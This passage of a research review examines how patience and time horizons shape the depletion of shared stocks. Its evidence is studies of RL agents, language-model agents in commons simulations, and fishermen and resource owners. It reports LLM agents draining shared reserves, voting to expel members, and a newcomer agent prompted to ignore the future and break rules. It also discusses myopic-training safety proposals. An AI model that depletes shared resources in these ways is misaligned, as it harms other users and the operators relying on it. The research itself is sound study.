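A trained agent may also empty a stock because it hasn't learned what its actions do. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024), each agent has a pasture of 500 units that grows by 0.5% per step. An agent burns 2 units of energy per step and can gather up to 5. If it gathers only when its energy runs low, the pasture supports it indefinitely. An agent that gathers 5 every step empties the pasture after about 140 steps and starves at around step 400.

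The agents had to learn within a single life. Lone agents quickly learned to gather as much as they could, and most of them died. With one of the two learning methods, 16% survived all 1,000 steps, but only because they had failed to learn the greedy strategy. When the researchers gave the networks a memory of the last 25 observations, lone agents often cut back in time as the resource declined. Even with this memory, members of groups of ten survived the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs.

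Payne and colleagues neither vary the discount factor γ nor report its value. But the reward was the same with and without the memory, so poor information, not the reward, caused at least part of the depletion. An earlier experiment they cite also suggests this, because a lone agent that could learn over several lives began to consume moderately after dying a few times.

The pasture example also shows that an agent with the usual discount factor, γ = 0.99, can still prefer to deplete a resource. If its reward is linear, gathering 5 units a step until the pasture is empty has a discounted value of about 376 units, while gathering only the regrowth of 2.5 units a step has a value of 250. The agent would prefer to gather only the regrowth if γ were above about 0.995.

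Changing γ in training also changes how well an agent learns. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) notes that at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its value, although some of its tasks last twice that long. Its experiments trained agents with γ of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1 and scored them on undiscounted reward. The lower values did better on all three tasks, probably in part because discounting makes training more stable. So if a researcher lowers γ and the resource stock ends up healthier, the reason might be that the agent learned better and not that it was more impatient.

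Barfuss and Mann also found that some agents acted as if they were more patient than their discount factor γ implied when they saw several neighbouring stock levels as one. These agents earned about 1% more than agents that saw each level separately. This means that γ alone doesn't determine how an agent treats a stock.

### The missing experiment

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that varies the discount factor γ or the episode length in a stock that can collapse and reports how much is left. *Kant-Q* (2026) comes close. It compares learning algorithms on a fishery that other researchers built to test language models. The lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month, up to that limit, for 12 months. The proposed algorithm, which learns one action for all the agents, kept the stock from collapsing for all 12 months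 while each agent caught 120 tons. The paper's measures include how many months the stock survives and how often agents take more than the lake can replace.

This design can't test a hard cut-off, because the agents see the stock but not the month. Agents that knew the date could take 10 tons a month for eleven months and all 20 in the last, 130 in total. The agents in the apple games, which saw only the squares around them, had no clock either. An agent with a cut-off strips its stock because it knows the end date, so none of these experiments is evidence about the one-day agent.

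The missing experiment would be cheap. One agent would draw on one stock that can disappear permanently, and the researcher would train copies at several values of γ on both sides of the threshold. *Why wait?* (2026) gives the best policies for comparison, which match the earlier results for a sole owner with logarithmic or linear utility. For a stock of 100 units that grows by 5% per step, the predictions after 20 steps are:

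| Discount factor γ | Stock left, logarithmic reward | Stock left, linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 217 | 265 |

An agent that leaves much less of the stock than its row predicts has learned badly, while one that matches the prediction is depleting the stock because it is impatient. With linear reward, the most patient agent never harvests while the stock can keep growing, so the stock would need a ceiling. Each γ would also need several training runs, since agents trained with the same γ can differ by chance.

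A second set of agents would have γ = 1, a visible clock and an end date of 5, 20 or 100 steps. In theory, they would leave none of the stock, however long the window, unless the researcher added a credit for what remained. Setting that credit too high or too low by known amounts would show how accurate an overseer has to be.

To measure extent in the same experiment, the researcher could add a larger stock that an agent can reach only by taking 20 steps and giving up some reward, and then shorten the route to 5 steps. The thresholds calculated earlier for such a stock predict which agents will ignore it, empty it or let it grow at each distance.

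## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can't set a finished language model's patience the way they set γ for an agent they train. Instead, they can let copies of the model draw on a shared stock, record how fast it falls, and compare that with what agents of known patience would do. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) did this in *Draining the Energy Commons* with a simulated energy reserve.

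### Four agents and one reserve

In each run, four copies of one model each manage a small site that produces and uses electricity. By day a site has 7.25 kWh to spare, which the agent can keep in its own battery or put into the shared reserve. At night the site needs 10 kWh, of which 3 kWh is flexible demand that the agent can switch off. An agent that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so four such agents are 11 kWh short in total. To cover its shortfall, an agent can switch off some flexible demand, draw on the reserve, or buy from the grid, which the prompt describes as expensive.

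The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. It regrows on the curve Clark describes for fish, fastest at half capacity and not at all when empty. Heavy use also wears down its capacity. The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and varied only the speed of regrowth, so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak regrowth. At 1.2, peak regrowth is 9.17 kWh a night, so the four agents could have kept the reserve going by using about 1.8 kWh less, or roughly half a kWh each out of the 3 kWh they could switch off.

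Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and a warning that heavy draws would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including itself. The agents had no instructions to cooperate or to save the reserve. Runs lasted 24 rounds, but the agents didn't know this. They saw the current state of the reserve and their own battery, had no record of what the others had drawn, and couldn't talk to each other.

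The study tested three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and xAI's Grok-4.3. Each model had ten runs in each of six conditions, for a total of 180. Four conditions covered the four demand levels with low reasoning effort, so the models did little thinking before answering. The other two were variants of the 1.2 condition, one with higher reasoning effort and one with both regrowth and demand increased.

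### How far the reserve fell

The main measure is the *reserve gap*, which is how far the reserve closes below half of its current capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. Each night's gap is the shortfall as a share of that level, or zero if there is no shortfall, and a run's score is the average over its 24 nights. For example, if the level were 30 kWh and the reserve closed above it for twelve nights, at 15 kWh for six and empty for the last six, the score would be (6 × 0.5 + 6 × 1)/24, or 0.375. An owner who discounts the future at all would keep the reserve somewhat below that level, so a small gap needn't be a mistake.

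| Model | Demand 0.8 | Demand 1.0 | Demand 1.1 | Demand 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

Almost no depletion occurred until demand exceeded peak regrowth. Within each family, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At 1.2, 29 of the 30 low-effort runs ended a night with the reserve effectively empty, on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. An empty reserve doesn't regrow, and the agents didn't refill it in any of these runs.

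At 1.2, the agents bought between 17 and 40 kWh from the grid per run, at least 93% of it in rounds 13 to 24. Drawing the reserve down in the first half harmed the same four agents in the second, contrary to the goal in their prompt.

### Comparing the models with agents of known patience

To judge whether this was impatience, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what agents with a known discount factor would do on the same reserve. The calculation has five steps:

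1. Each simulated user loses one point for every kWh it buys from the grid and half a point for every kWh it switches off. Later losses count less, according to γ.
2. A user's strategy consists of three fixed fractions: how much of its surplus it contributes, how much flexible demand it switches off, and how much of its remaining need it requests from the reserve.
3. For a *social planner*, the researchers look for the one strategy that gives the best total for all four users.
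4. For *open access*, each user cares only about its own points. A program starts with a few candidate strategies and finds a mixture of them that is stable among those candidates. It then searches for a strategy that would do better against the mixture, adds it, and repeats this until no strategy it can find gains more than about 5%.
5. The program runs the reserve forward using the average of the final mixture and records the reserve gap.

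The planner preserves the reserve at all four demand levels, even with γ = 0.90, so the depletion was avoidable. Under open access, the result depends on γ.

| Open-access users | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.91 | γ = 0.92 | γ = 0.93 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 1.1 | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Demand 1.2 | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Demand 1.2, fast regrowth | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

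Self-interested users with γ = 0.95 leave no gap. Those with γ = 0.90 empty the reserve, and their gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 are close to Grok's 0.355 and 0.576. At both levels of scarcity, Gemini's gaps lie between those for γ = 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's lie between those for 0.91 and 0.92. The researchers conclude that the models behave like impatient optimisers, judging by what happens to the reserve.

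The benchmark also separates the effects of rivalry and impatience. At γ = 0.90 the planner saves the reserve and the four rivals empty it, while at γ = 0.95 the rivals save it too. In this calculation depletion requires both rivalry and impatience, which agrees with the theory of shared stocks.

### What the match with γ = 0.90 means

The match is less informative than it looks because these two conditions cannot distinguish γ = 0.90 from complete indifference to the future. If all four agents stored their whole surplus and then requested everything they still needed every night until the reserve ran out, the study's equations would give a reserve gap of about 0.355 at demand 1.1 and 0.582 at demand 1.2. The open-access users with γ = 0.90 have the same gaps to within rounding, so they are not holding anything back. Agents with γ = 0 would also request their full need, and the reserve would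 fall in the same way.

Grok seems to have requested its full need. Its requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.11 times peak regrowth, which matches requesting the full need. In the fast-regrowth condition, requesting the full need gives a gap of about 0.72, and Grok's gap was 0.717. GPT and Gemini both had gaps of 0.630. Users with γ = 0.90 hold back in that condition and have a gap of 0.193, far below all three model families. So the γ of 0.90 to 0.92 that seems to fit the models in the main conditions doesn't fit them when the reserve regrows faster.

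Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't estimate a discount factor inside the models, and that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. A model that considers only how much it needs tonight, and never works out the regrowth, would also request its full need, so it would look perfectly impatient without having weighed the present against the future.

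The agents may also have depleted the reserve because they didn't know when the run would end. An agent that thinks each round has a 10% chance of being the last has reason to act as if γ were 0.90, even if it values every round equally. The researchers note that depletion began early, which makes it unlikely that the agents were emptying the reserve for a known ending. But they could still have expected that the run might stop at any time.

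The benchmark may also understate how much patient users would take, because its users commit to fixed fractions and can't respond when the stock changes. Amir and Nannerup showed that users who commit in advance can take less than users who react to the stock. Patient users who could react might therefore deplete the reserve at γ = 0.95 too, which would make the models less unusual than the comparison implies. The researchers acknowledge that their search doesn't find equilibria in which users react to the stock. The search also returns only one equilibrium, although Sorger showed that games like this can have many.

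At demand 1.2, high reasoning effort narrowed the gap for only one model family, Gemini, from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but both changes could be due to chance. Gemini's goal was the same at both settings, so its original depletion was probably a planning failure, at least in large part. The GPT and Grok results are harder to interpret, because the extra reasoning may not have gone into working out the regrowth.

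### The remark on myopic optimisation

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues relate their results to MONA, which trains agents on one step at a time. They accept that MONA can stop a single agent from carrying out harmful long-term plans, but are concerned that many agents with narrow horizons, acting on one shared stock, can still do long-term harm that none of them planned. They say this could happen with shared computing power and emergency reserves.

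This is a reasonable extension of Demski's argument, but the experiment doesn't test it. Nobody trained these models to be myopic, and their prompt gave them a long-term goal. A MONA agent's reward would also include an overseer's approval, which could penalise heavy draws, although four overseers who each looked after one site might approve them all. The experiment also doesn't show how much an agent would bring within its reach, since the agents had no second reserve to take over and no way to exclude each other. Even their rate of use was limited, because no agent could request more than it needed that night.

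### An older fishery

Experiments of this kind go back to GovSim, the fishery with a monthly doubling stock on which *Kant-Q* compared learning algorithms. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built it for language models in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. They choose their catches in private, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery closes for good, and a run counts as a survival if it lasts 12 months. The prompt gives each agent the goal of earning as much as possible in the long run.

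Conserving a stock that doubles every month takes little patience. A sole owner with linear utility would leave it to grow at any discount factor γ above 0.5. It takes more patience when others also harvest. If the others each take 10 tons, an agent can take the remaining 60 and close the fishery, or take 10 a month indefinitely. The second option is worth more only if γ is above about 0.83. That is an effective horizon of six months, which is still short for agents whose instructions mention income over many months.

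Most models failed anyway. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen in the fishery and in two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53% of runs, while many of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month. All of these models are now more than two years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern of failures is still useful.

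GPT-4-turbo sustained the lake in all five fishery runs, but the river in only one run and the pasture in none. The equations, the number of agents and the length of the run were the same in each scenario, so a fixed discount factor would have produced the same behaviour in all three. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because the agent has to track two quantities, such as sheep and grass, while in the fishery it tracks only fish.

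Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, running each setup three times, and found that the same models passed and failed as in the original study. They then rewrote it as a shared house where the agents have to clear away trash, again without changing the arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B, which had both emptied the lake in the first month, lasted the full year in every run. The researchers attributed the change to loss aversion, a tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Agents also proposed taking turns, which never happened in the fishery.

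### A sentence that supplies the arithmetic

Piatti and colleagues also tried doing the calculation for the agents. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the catch above which the stock would shrink next month if everyone took that much. They call this *universalization*, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Across models, runs lasted four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku went from emptying the lake in the first month to surviving all 12 months in every run. Curvo and colleagues found the same improvement in GPT-4o-mini.

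The sentence didn't change the agents' goal or reward restraint, so it should have had very little effect if the models had understood the lake and preferred fish now to fish later. Many of these models therefore seem to have used resources heavily because they hadn't worked out the consequences. But the sentence may also have helped by giving all five agents the same number to settle on, since even a meaningless shared signal helped the trained agents of Danassis and colleagues to coordinate. With the sentence, Llama-3-70B sustained the lake and the river in every run but still lost the pasture in the first month.

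Results from a different game support the same conclusion. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for industry and military power while drawing on a shared biosphere, and falsely told them that it could regrow. Agents depleted the biosphere more slowly when they were also told its current level.

Newer models still fail when agents need a minimum catch to survive. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran GovSim's fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and added a rule that each agent needs seven units a round or it drops out permanently. The standard lake can yield 50 units a round, more than the 35 the five agents need, but only 52.5% of runs reached the end without an agent starving.

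In another version, the lake shrinks until it yields 32.5 units a round. The early surplus exactly covers the later shortage if the agents save some of their catch, and 5% of runs avoided starvation. In the harshest version, the yield falls to 28 units, which can't feed everyone. No run avoided starvation, but depletion in this version is poor evidence of impatience, since an agent that will starve this month has to fish whatever its horizon.

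Rehm mainly tested whether agents could save the fishery by writing laws for it. On the standard lake, lawmaking raised the share of runs without starvation to 75%, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the harshest lake, the share with lawmaking was only 2.5%, and extended reasoning raised it to 27.5%. All eleven runs that succeeded with extended reasoning did so by expelling members, which left fewer agents to feed.

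In one of Rehm's tests, agents voted on a law that would expel a member. The law received 8% of votes when the expulsion was immediate and the ballot named the member, and 55% when the expulsion was put off until a future crisis. The agents may have discounted a distant harm, but the delayed version's ballot named no victim, which may have mattered more than the delay.

### Agents that don't care about the future

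In GovSim, one agent's instructions shorten its horizon. Piatti and colleagues added this agent after four others had fished together for three months. Its prompt said that it didn't care whether the lake would have fish in the future and only wanted to make money. The researchers say that all the agents ran on GPT-4o.

At first, the newcomer behaved as critics of short horizons would expect. In one run described in the paper, it took a large catch on arrival, then cut back in later months after discussing it with the others. The lake survived in all five runs, but the pasture lasted an average of 4.4 months with the newcomer and 6.6 without, and the river lasted 3.4 months with the newcomer and 9.2 without.

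This is weak evidence about horizons, because the same prompt told the newcomer to take risks and break rules, and the newcomer did not know what the others had agreed. A better test would change only the sentence about the future. Still, talking to the others could restrain an agent with such a prompt. A trained agent with a low γ would have no reason to catch less today because of what others said, unless they could punish it within its window.

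Curvo and colleagues found that the lake's survival depended on the number of heavy users. They mixed GPT-4o-mini, which empties the lake when it fishes only with copies of itself, with DeepSeek-V3, which conserves it. One GPT-4o-mini among four DeepSeek-V3 agents did no lasting damage in any of three runs. With two, the lake survived in one run of three, and with three or four it was empty within a month or two. GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch after the agents talked, but they first talked after the first harvest, when groups with several heavy users had already taken too much.

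### What a known ending does

GovSim can't show whether language models strip a stock before a known ending, because its prompt doesn't name a last month. The closest thing to a result on final harvests is in Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars for 12 rounds, and the pool doubles each round up to that limit. In one version, three of the agents are "peasants" who can each take at most 30 dollars a round. The fourth, the "king", sees what they took and can then take any amount of what remains. Borah charts one surviving run each for GPT-4o and o3. In both, the king takes very little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last round.

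This is the pattern theory predicts for a patient agent with a cut-off. It suggests that the king knew which round was the last, although two runs, picked because the pool survived, can't show how common the behaviour is. Borah's payoffs also make emptying the pool a close decision. In each round an agent receives a third of what it takes and a quarter of what is left in the pool. In the last round, each dollar the king takes earns it about 33 cents and reduces its share of the remainder by 25 cents, so it gains about 8 cents per dollar by emptying the pool. The quarter share is a form of leftover value, and if it were a little over a third, the king would have had no reason to take anything at the end.

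In Borah's main comparison, five of the six models kept the shared pool going for all 12 rounds in every run when all four agents had equal rights. With a king, only GPT-4o did. GPT-5's pool survived every run under equal rights but none with a king, when it lasted about four rounds. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what remained and ended the game in the first round.

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, a higher rate of taking by the dominant agent went with an earlier collapse. These results don't support the hope that a language model will use a stock more gently once it controls more of it. Olson's settled bandit, who controls the country and so has reason to spare it, would have done better than the king. The king is not in quite the same position, though, since the peasants still draw on the pool and it can't shut them out.

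### One model with no rivals

All of these experiments have several agents share one stock, so they can't separate a model's impatience from its expectations about the others. GovSim comes close with a test in which Piatti and colleagues asked a single model how much it would catch, with no discussion and no later rounds. Averaged over the three scenarios, no model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time, and the models that chose sustainable amounts more often also lasted longer in the full simulation. But the prompt still mentioned four other users, and a model might have chosen a large catch because it expected them to fish heavily.

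The energy reserve would allow a cleaner test, with one model managing all four sites under the same prompt and equations. The benchmark's planner saves the reserve at γ = 0.90, and by the rule for a sole owner, one user would exhaust a reserve with that regrowth only if γ were below about 0.62. If Grok still requested its full need every night, the reason couldn't be rivalry and would have to be very steep discounting or a failure to work out the regrowth. Adding the universalization sentence would help to tell these two apart. If Grok saved the reserve, the original depletion would look like a response to rivals.

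The researchers could use the same set-up to vary the horizon by instruction, telling one group of agents that only tonight's supply matters, another that the run ends after round 24, and a third that it has no end. Before drawing conclusions about patience, they would have to check that each model could work out the best plan for its instructions, because a model that requests its full need under all three is not responding to its horizon.

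## Field observations of people and of deployed AI agents

Researchers can measure a person's patience by offering a choice between a small payment soon and a larger one later, but they can't set it, just as they can't set a finished language model's. They compare the person's choice with how the same person uses a real resource. Fishermen suit these studies because their income depends on a stock that regrows only if some of the fish are left in the water.

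### Fishermen and their nets

In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied Brazilian fishermen whose main and often only income came from fishing grounds open to everyone. They measured the fishermen's impatience and cooperativeness in experiments and compared the results with the mesh size of their nets. A fine mesh catches small fish before they have grown or bred, which brings in more today and leaves less for everyone later. More impatient fishermen were more likely to exploit the stock, as were less cooperative ones. The two traits were distinct, so the link between impatience and exploitation doesn't just reflect a tendency for selfish people to be short-sighted.

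Mesh size affects the intensity of resource use but not its extent, so the result is the most direct field evidence for Demski's view that impatient agents use what they already control more intensively.

Tests of patience are crude, though. Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017), in *Impulsivity, Voluntary Cooperation, and Denunciation among Fishermen*, offered 112 fishermen at a Brazilian lake, who earned about 12 reais a day, either 1.5 reais immediately or 3 reais the next day. Fifty took the smaller sum. Taken literally, their choice implies a discount factor of at most 0.5 per day, so a payment a week away would keep less than 1% of its value. Someone who discounted the future that steeply would have little reason to mend a net. The choice probably also reflects a need for cash that day, or doubt about the next day's payment, although the fishermen could collect it from a village leader they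 trusted.

In that study, 34 of the 50 impatient fishermen said they would report someone for catching even a very few small fish, compared with 30 of the 62 patient ones. The law forbids catching small fish, but the authorities hardly enforce it. Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt think impulsive people are more likely to act on a sudden urge to punish. Discounting the future could have the same effect, because reporting someone is satisfying now and any revenge comes later. In the apple-gathering game that researchers ran with trained agents, attacking lowered an agent's reward immediately and raised it later, and the patient agents attacked more. The fishing study recorded only what the fishermen said they would do, so it is weak evidence that impatience protects a lake.

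### The opposite result in Zanzibar

Javaid, Kulesz and colleagues (2016), in *Time Preferences and Natural Resource Extraction Behavior*, started from the same prediction and found the reverse. They recruited 240 fishers in ten villages and analysed 188 after dropping those who made inconsistent choices. Each fisher chose ten times between a smaller payment and a larger one two weeks later, and the researchers paid out one of these choices. The average two-week discount factor was 0.63. About a fifth of the fishers showed *present bias*, meaning they discounted the two-week wait more heavily when the earlier payment was available that same day.

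Javaid and colleagues used fishers' income per hour of fishing, taken from a questionnaire, as one measure of extraction. Fishers with present bias earned less. The researchers also had groups of six play a game in which each fisher privately took tokens from a common pool and the group divided whatever was left. The more impatient fishers took fewer tokens.

The game is a poor test of patience. Under the paper's payoff formula, players get back only a sixth of each token they leave in the pool, so a selfish player does best to take as many as possible, whatever their discount factor. In half of the groups, the researchers paid out the shared tokens two weeks late, which at a discount factor of 0.63 reduces the value of that sixth to about a tenth of a token. How much a player takes probably depends more on generosity or on understanding the rules than on patience, and the researchers attribute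 part of their result to differences in cognitive ability.

Income per hour is more informative. Javaid and colleagues say it varies mostly because some fishers have higher-intensity gear and use it better, and they attribute part of the result to impatient fishers investing less in their ability to catch fish. Suppose a piece of gear costs 100 dollars and then adds 20 dollars of income every two weeks. A fisher with a two-week discount factor of 0.9 values the extra income at 180 dollars and buys the gear, while a fisher with a factor of 0.63 values it at 34 dollars and doesn't. Farzin makes the same argument about mines.

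The Brazilian and Zanzibari results may therefore be compatible. Mesh size affects how thoroughly a fisherman empties the water he fishes, while income per hour depends partly on how many fish his boat and gear bring within reach. An impatient fisherman with a cheap, fine net could do more damage near the shore and still catch less than a patient one with a better boat. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring mesh size and hourly income for the same fishermen.

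Javaid and colleagues suggest another difference, that the Brazilian fishermen had a weak form of private property while the Zanzibari fishers shared a common resource. But Fehr and Leibbrandt describe the Brazilian grounds as open access, so it is unclear how different the two settings were.

Johnson and Saunders (2014), in *Time preferences and the management of coral reef fisheries*, tested 153 fishers and 197 professional scuba divers on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Bonaire. They measured patience with real payments of 20 to 50 florins, the larger being about a day's income, and asked which limits on fishing gear and which protected areas people would support. The divers were more patient on average, with a mean discount factor of 0.91 compared with 0.82 for the fishers. Discount factors predicted the divers' views on the rules but not the fishers'. Present bias did predict fishers'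 views, mainly on Curaçao. These results concern support for rules and don't show who catches more fish, and many of the rules would have restricted fishers but not divers.

A difficulty for all of these studies is that poorer people tend to be less patient in such tests. Haushofer and Fehr (2019), in *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, tested whether low income causes the impatience. They gave laboratory participants random starting sums, had them work for more, and then gave some of them random gains or losses. Losses raised discount rates. If a lake is already overfished, the fall in income could therefore make its fishermen impatient, and researchers would find impatience and depletion together even if patience had no effect on how anyone fished.

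### Insecure owners of forests and oil

An owner who expects to lose a resource soon acts like an impatient one, as with the logging firm that feared a hostile government, or Olson's roving bandits. Economists can therefore study short horizons by comparing places where ownership is secure with places where it isn't. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, did this for forests and oil. In their model, an owner who can earn interest r elsewhere, and who has a probability π of losing the asset each year, multiplies next year's income by

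(1−π)/(1+r)

At an interest rate of 5%, a 10% yearly risk of loss shortens the owner's effective horizon from 21 years to 7.

Bohn and Deacon estimated π from politics and investment because nobody can observe it directly. Using more than 3,000 yearly observations of national investment rates, they identified which types of government and upheaval went with low investment, after allowing for economic differences. Parliamentary democracies invested the most and monarchies the least, a gap of 8.5% of national output. Frequent revolutions also went with less investment. Bohn and Deacon combined these political factors into an index of ownership security and used it to explain what happened to forests and oil.

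The figures below come from the 1997 working paper and show the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the index, a typical difference between countries. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Deacon and Bohn, 2000), the later journal article, also reports a significant and quantitatively important effect on both resources.

| Measure | Where ownership is more secure |
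|---|---|
| Five-year change in forest area | 2.3 percentage points higher |
| Oil wells drilled per year | 46% more |
| Oil pumped per year, as a share of known reserves | 25% more |

Bohn and Deacon found that countries with insecure ownership lost more forest but pumped their oil more slowly. They attribute the difference to the equipment each resource needs. People can clear a forest with ordinary labour, so an owner who fears losing it has reason to cut it now. Extracting oil first requires wells and production equipment, which the owner could also lose. They believe the oil result was the first empirical confirmation of Farzin's point that a higher discount rate can slow depletion.

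The oil figures complicate the idea that impatience reduces extent and raises intensity. Drilling measures extent, because it brings more oil within reach, and the share of known reserves pumped each year measures intensity. Insecurity was associated with less of both. When using a stock faster requires equipment, impatience can slow its use even after the owner has found it. The forest figure doesn't separate extent from intensity, because forest area shrinks both when people start clearing new places and when they clear old ones more completely.

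### How strong the evidence on ownership is

The oil estimates compare countries that differ in many ways besides the security of ownership. When Bohn and Deacon allowed each country its own baseline, the index no longer had a statistically significant effect on drilling or production. They point out that the index varies little within a country over time, which makes an effect hard to detect with this test. For the same reason, the data can't rule out that some other lasting difference between secure and insecure countries explains the estimates.

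The researchers also analyzed oil production separately in 25 countries. In 18, the security index made no significant difference. When ownership was less secure, production was slower in four countries, including Mexico and Peru, and faster in Iran, Iraq and Oman. Ownership in these last three was very insecure and its security changed a lot, and the researchers suggest that short-run considerations dominated there. Pumping more from existing wells is a quick response to danger, while building fewer wells takes years to reduce output.

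Another test separated the index into its parts. Production was faster under democracies, but it was also faster where assassinations and guerrilla warfare were common, which the index counts as signs of insecurity. Bohn and Deacon suggest that the type of government indicates the risk to equipment, while political violence indicates the risk to the oil in the ground. An owner who fears losing the oil extracts it faster, but an owner who fears losing the equipment doesn't buy it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data and acknowledge that others are possible. Still, it is consistent with the single-owner theory, in which the effect of impatience depends on whether the owner has already paid for the equipment.

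The forest estimate has fewer theoretical complications but rests on less data, covering 71 countries from 1980 to 1985. The 2.3 points are about half the average change in forest area, so the effect is large if it is real. But it halves, and is no longer statistically significant, when the researchers use a method that gives less weight to countries with extreme values. It falls by 40% when they allow for latitude, though it recovers if they also leave out rich countries. They found no significant link in countries with mainly open forest, such as savannah. They cite earlier studies of Ecuador and of land titles on the Brazilian frontier that also connect weak property rights with deforestation. Insecure property rights probably speed up the loss of dense forest, but this estimate is not a reliable measure of how much.

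*Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources*, a later theoretical paper, also calls the evidence on ownership risk mixed. It explains this with a model in which several firms share a resource and some will lose access, though nobody knows in advance which. Such a risk might not speed up extraction, partly because a firm that keeps its access will have fewer rivals, so whatever it leaves now is worth more to it.

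### What carries over to AI agents

The nearest equivalent of insecure ownership for an AI agent is revocable access. If the agent cares only about what it can do with its permissions, the risk of losing them shortens its effective horizon, just as the risk of confiscation shortens an owner's. Frequent resets, which an operator might introduce for safety, would then give a patient agent a reason to use up whatever it can reach. They would also make the agent less likely to start projects that need a long set-up, as with the oil wells.

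How impatience affects the use of a resource therefore depends on whether using it faster requires investment first. Filling a shared disk, like clearing a forest, usually requires no upfront investment, but building a data centre, like drilling for oil, does require it.

The sizes of the effects in fishermen don't carry over to AI agents. A fisherman has to eat this week, may fear a neighbour's revenge, and lives under laws and customs about who may fish where. An AI agent has none of these pressures unless its designers put them into its objective or environment. AI agents would be easier to study in one respect, because a designer can set γ at random and so rule out poverty or a depleted lake as the cause of the agent's impatience, which researchers can't do for the fishermen.

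### Agents at work

Companies that deploy AI agents can record each job's computing time, cost and tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). A limited search found no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 in which a deployed agent's horizon varied while its goal, budget and tools stayed the same. The search therefore found no field evidence for or against the idea that shortening a deployed agent's horizon makes it use resources more intensively.

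Ordinary usage records can't fill the gap, because an agent's use per hour can rise for reasons unrelated to patience. Suppose a programming job takes one agent 600,000 tokens. With three hours available, the agent uses 200,000 tokens an hour. With a one-hour limit, three copies share the work, but each has to read the same files, so the total rises to 750,000. Use per hour is almost four times as high, and total use is 25% higher. A perfectly patient agent would do the same if it had to finish within the hour.

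A spending limit caps the total an agent can spend without necessarily affecting its pace. A cut-off date gives an agent a reason to use up its budget only while more spending keeps improving the result. Once an agent has fixed a bug, for example, using more tokens doesn't improve the result, so it may stop with most of its budget left. The share of its budget that an agent uses therefore doesn't show whether it is patient, because that share also depends on the size of the job.

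The people who set the limits also choose them to suit the job. They might give an urgent repair one hour and a large budget, and an overnight clean-up eight hours and a small one. Comparing the two would show higher spending per hour under the shorter limit even if the limit itself had no effect. The oil estimates have the same weakness, and in both cases the remedy is to compare one agent with itself under different limits.

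Tokens may also be the wrong thing to count, because one agent's use of them usually leaves no fewer for the next. Critics of short horizons worry about stocks that others will need later, such as an account balance or a shared allowance of requests to an outside service. If ten jobs share a weekly allowance of 10,000 requests and one agent uses 4,000 on Monday, only 6,000 remain for the rest of the week, and the agent's token bill would not show this.

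A company with many similar jobs could test this cheaply. It would give agents a job that takes about 20 minutes and randomly tell each one that its work ends in one hour, in eight hours, or at no fixed time. The agents would have the same model, tools and token budget, and each would draw on its own copy of an allowance that later jobs also need. Even the one-hour limit leaves plenty of time, so no agent would need to hurry. If the agents with that limit left less of the allowance than the others, the shorter limit would be the likely reason.

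A model might ignore the stated end time, so equal resource use across the groups wouldn't show that horizons have no effect. To check for this, the company could add a job in which waiting two hours clearly gives a better result, and see whether only the agents with more than two hours left choose to wait.
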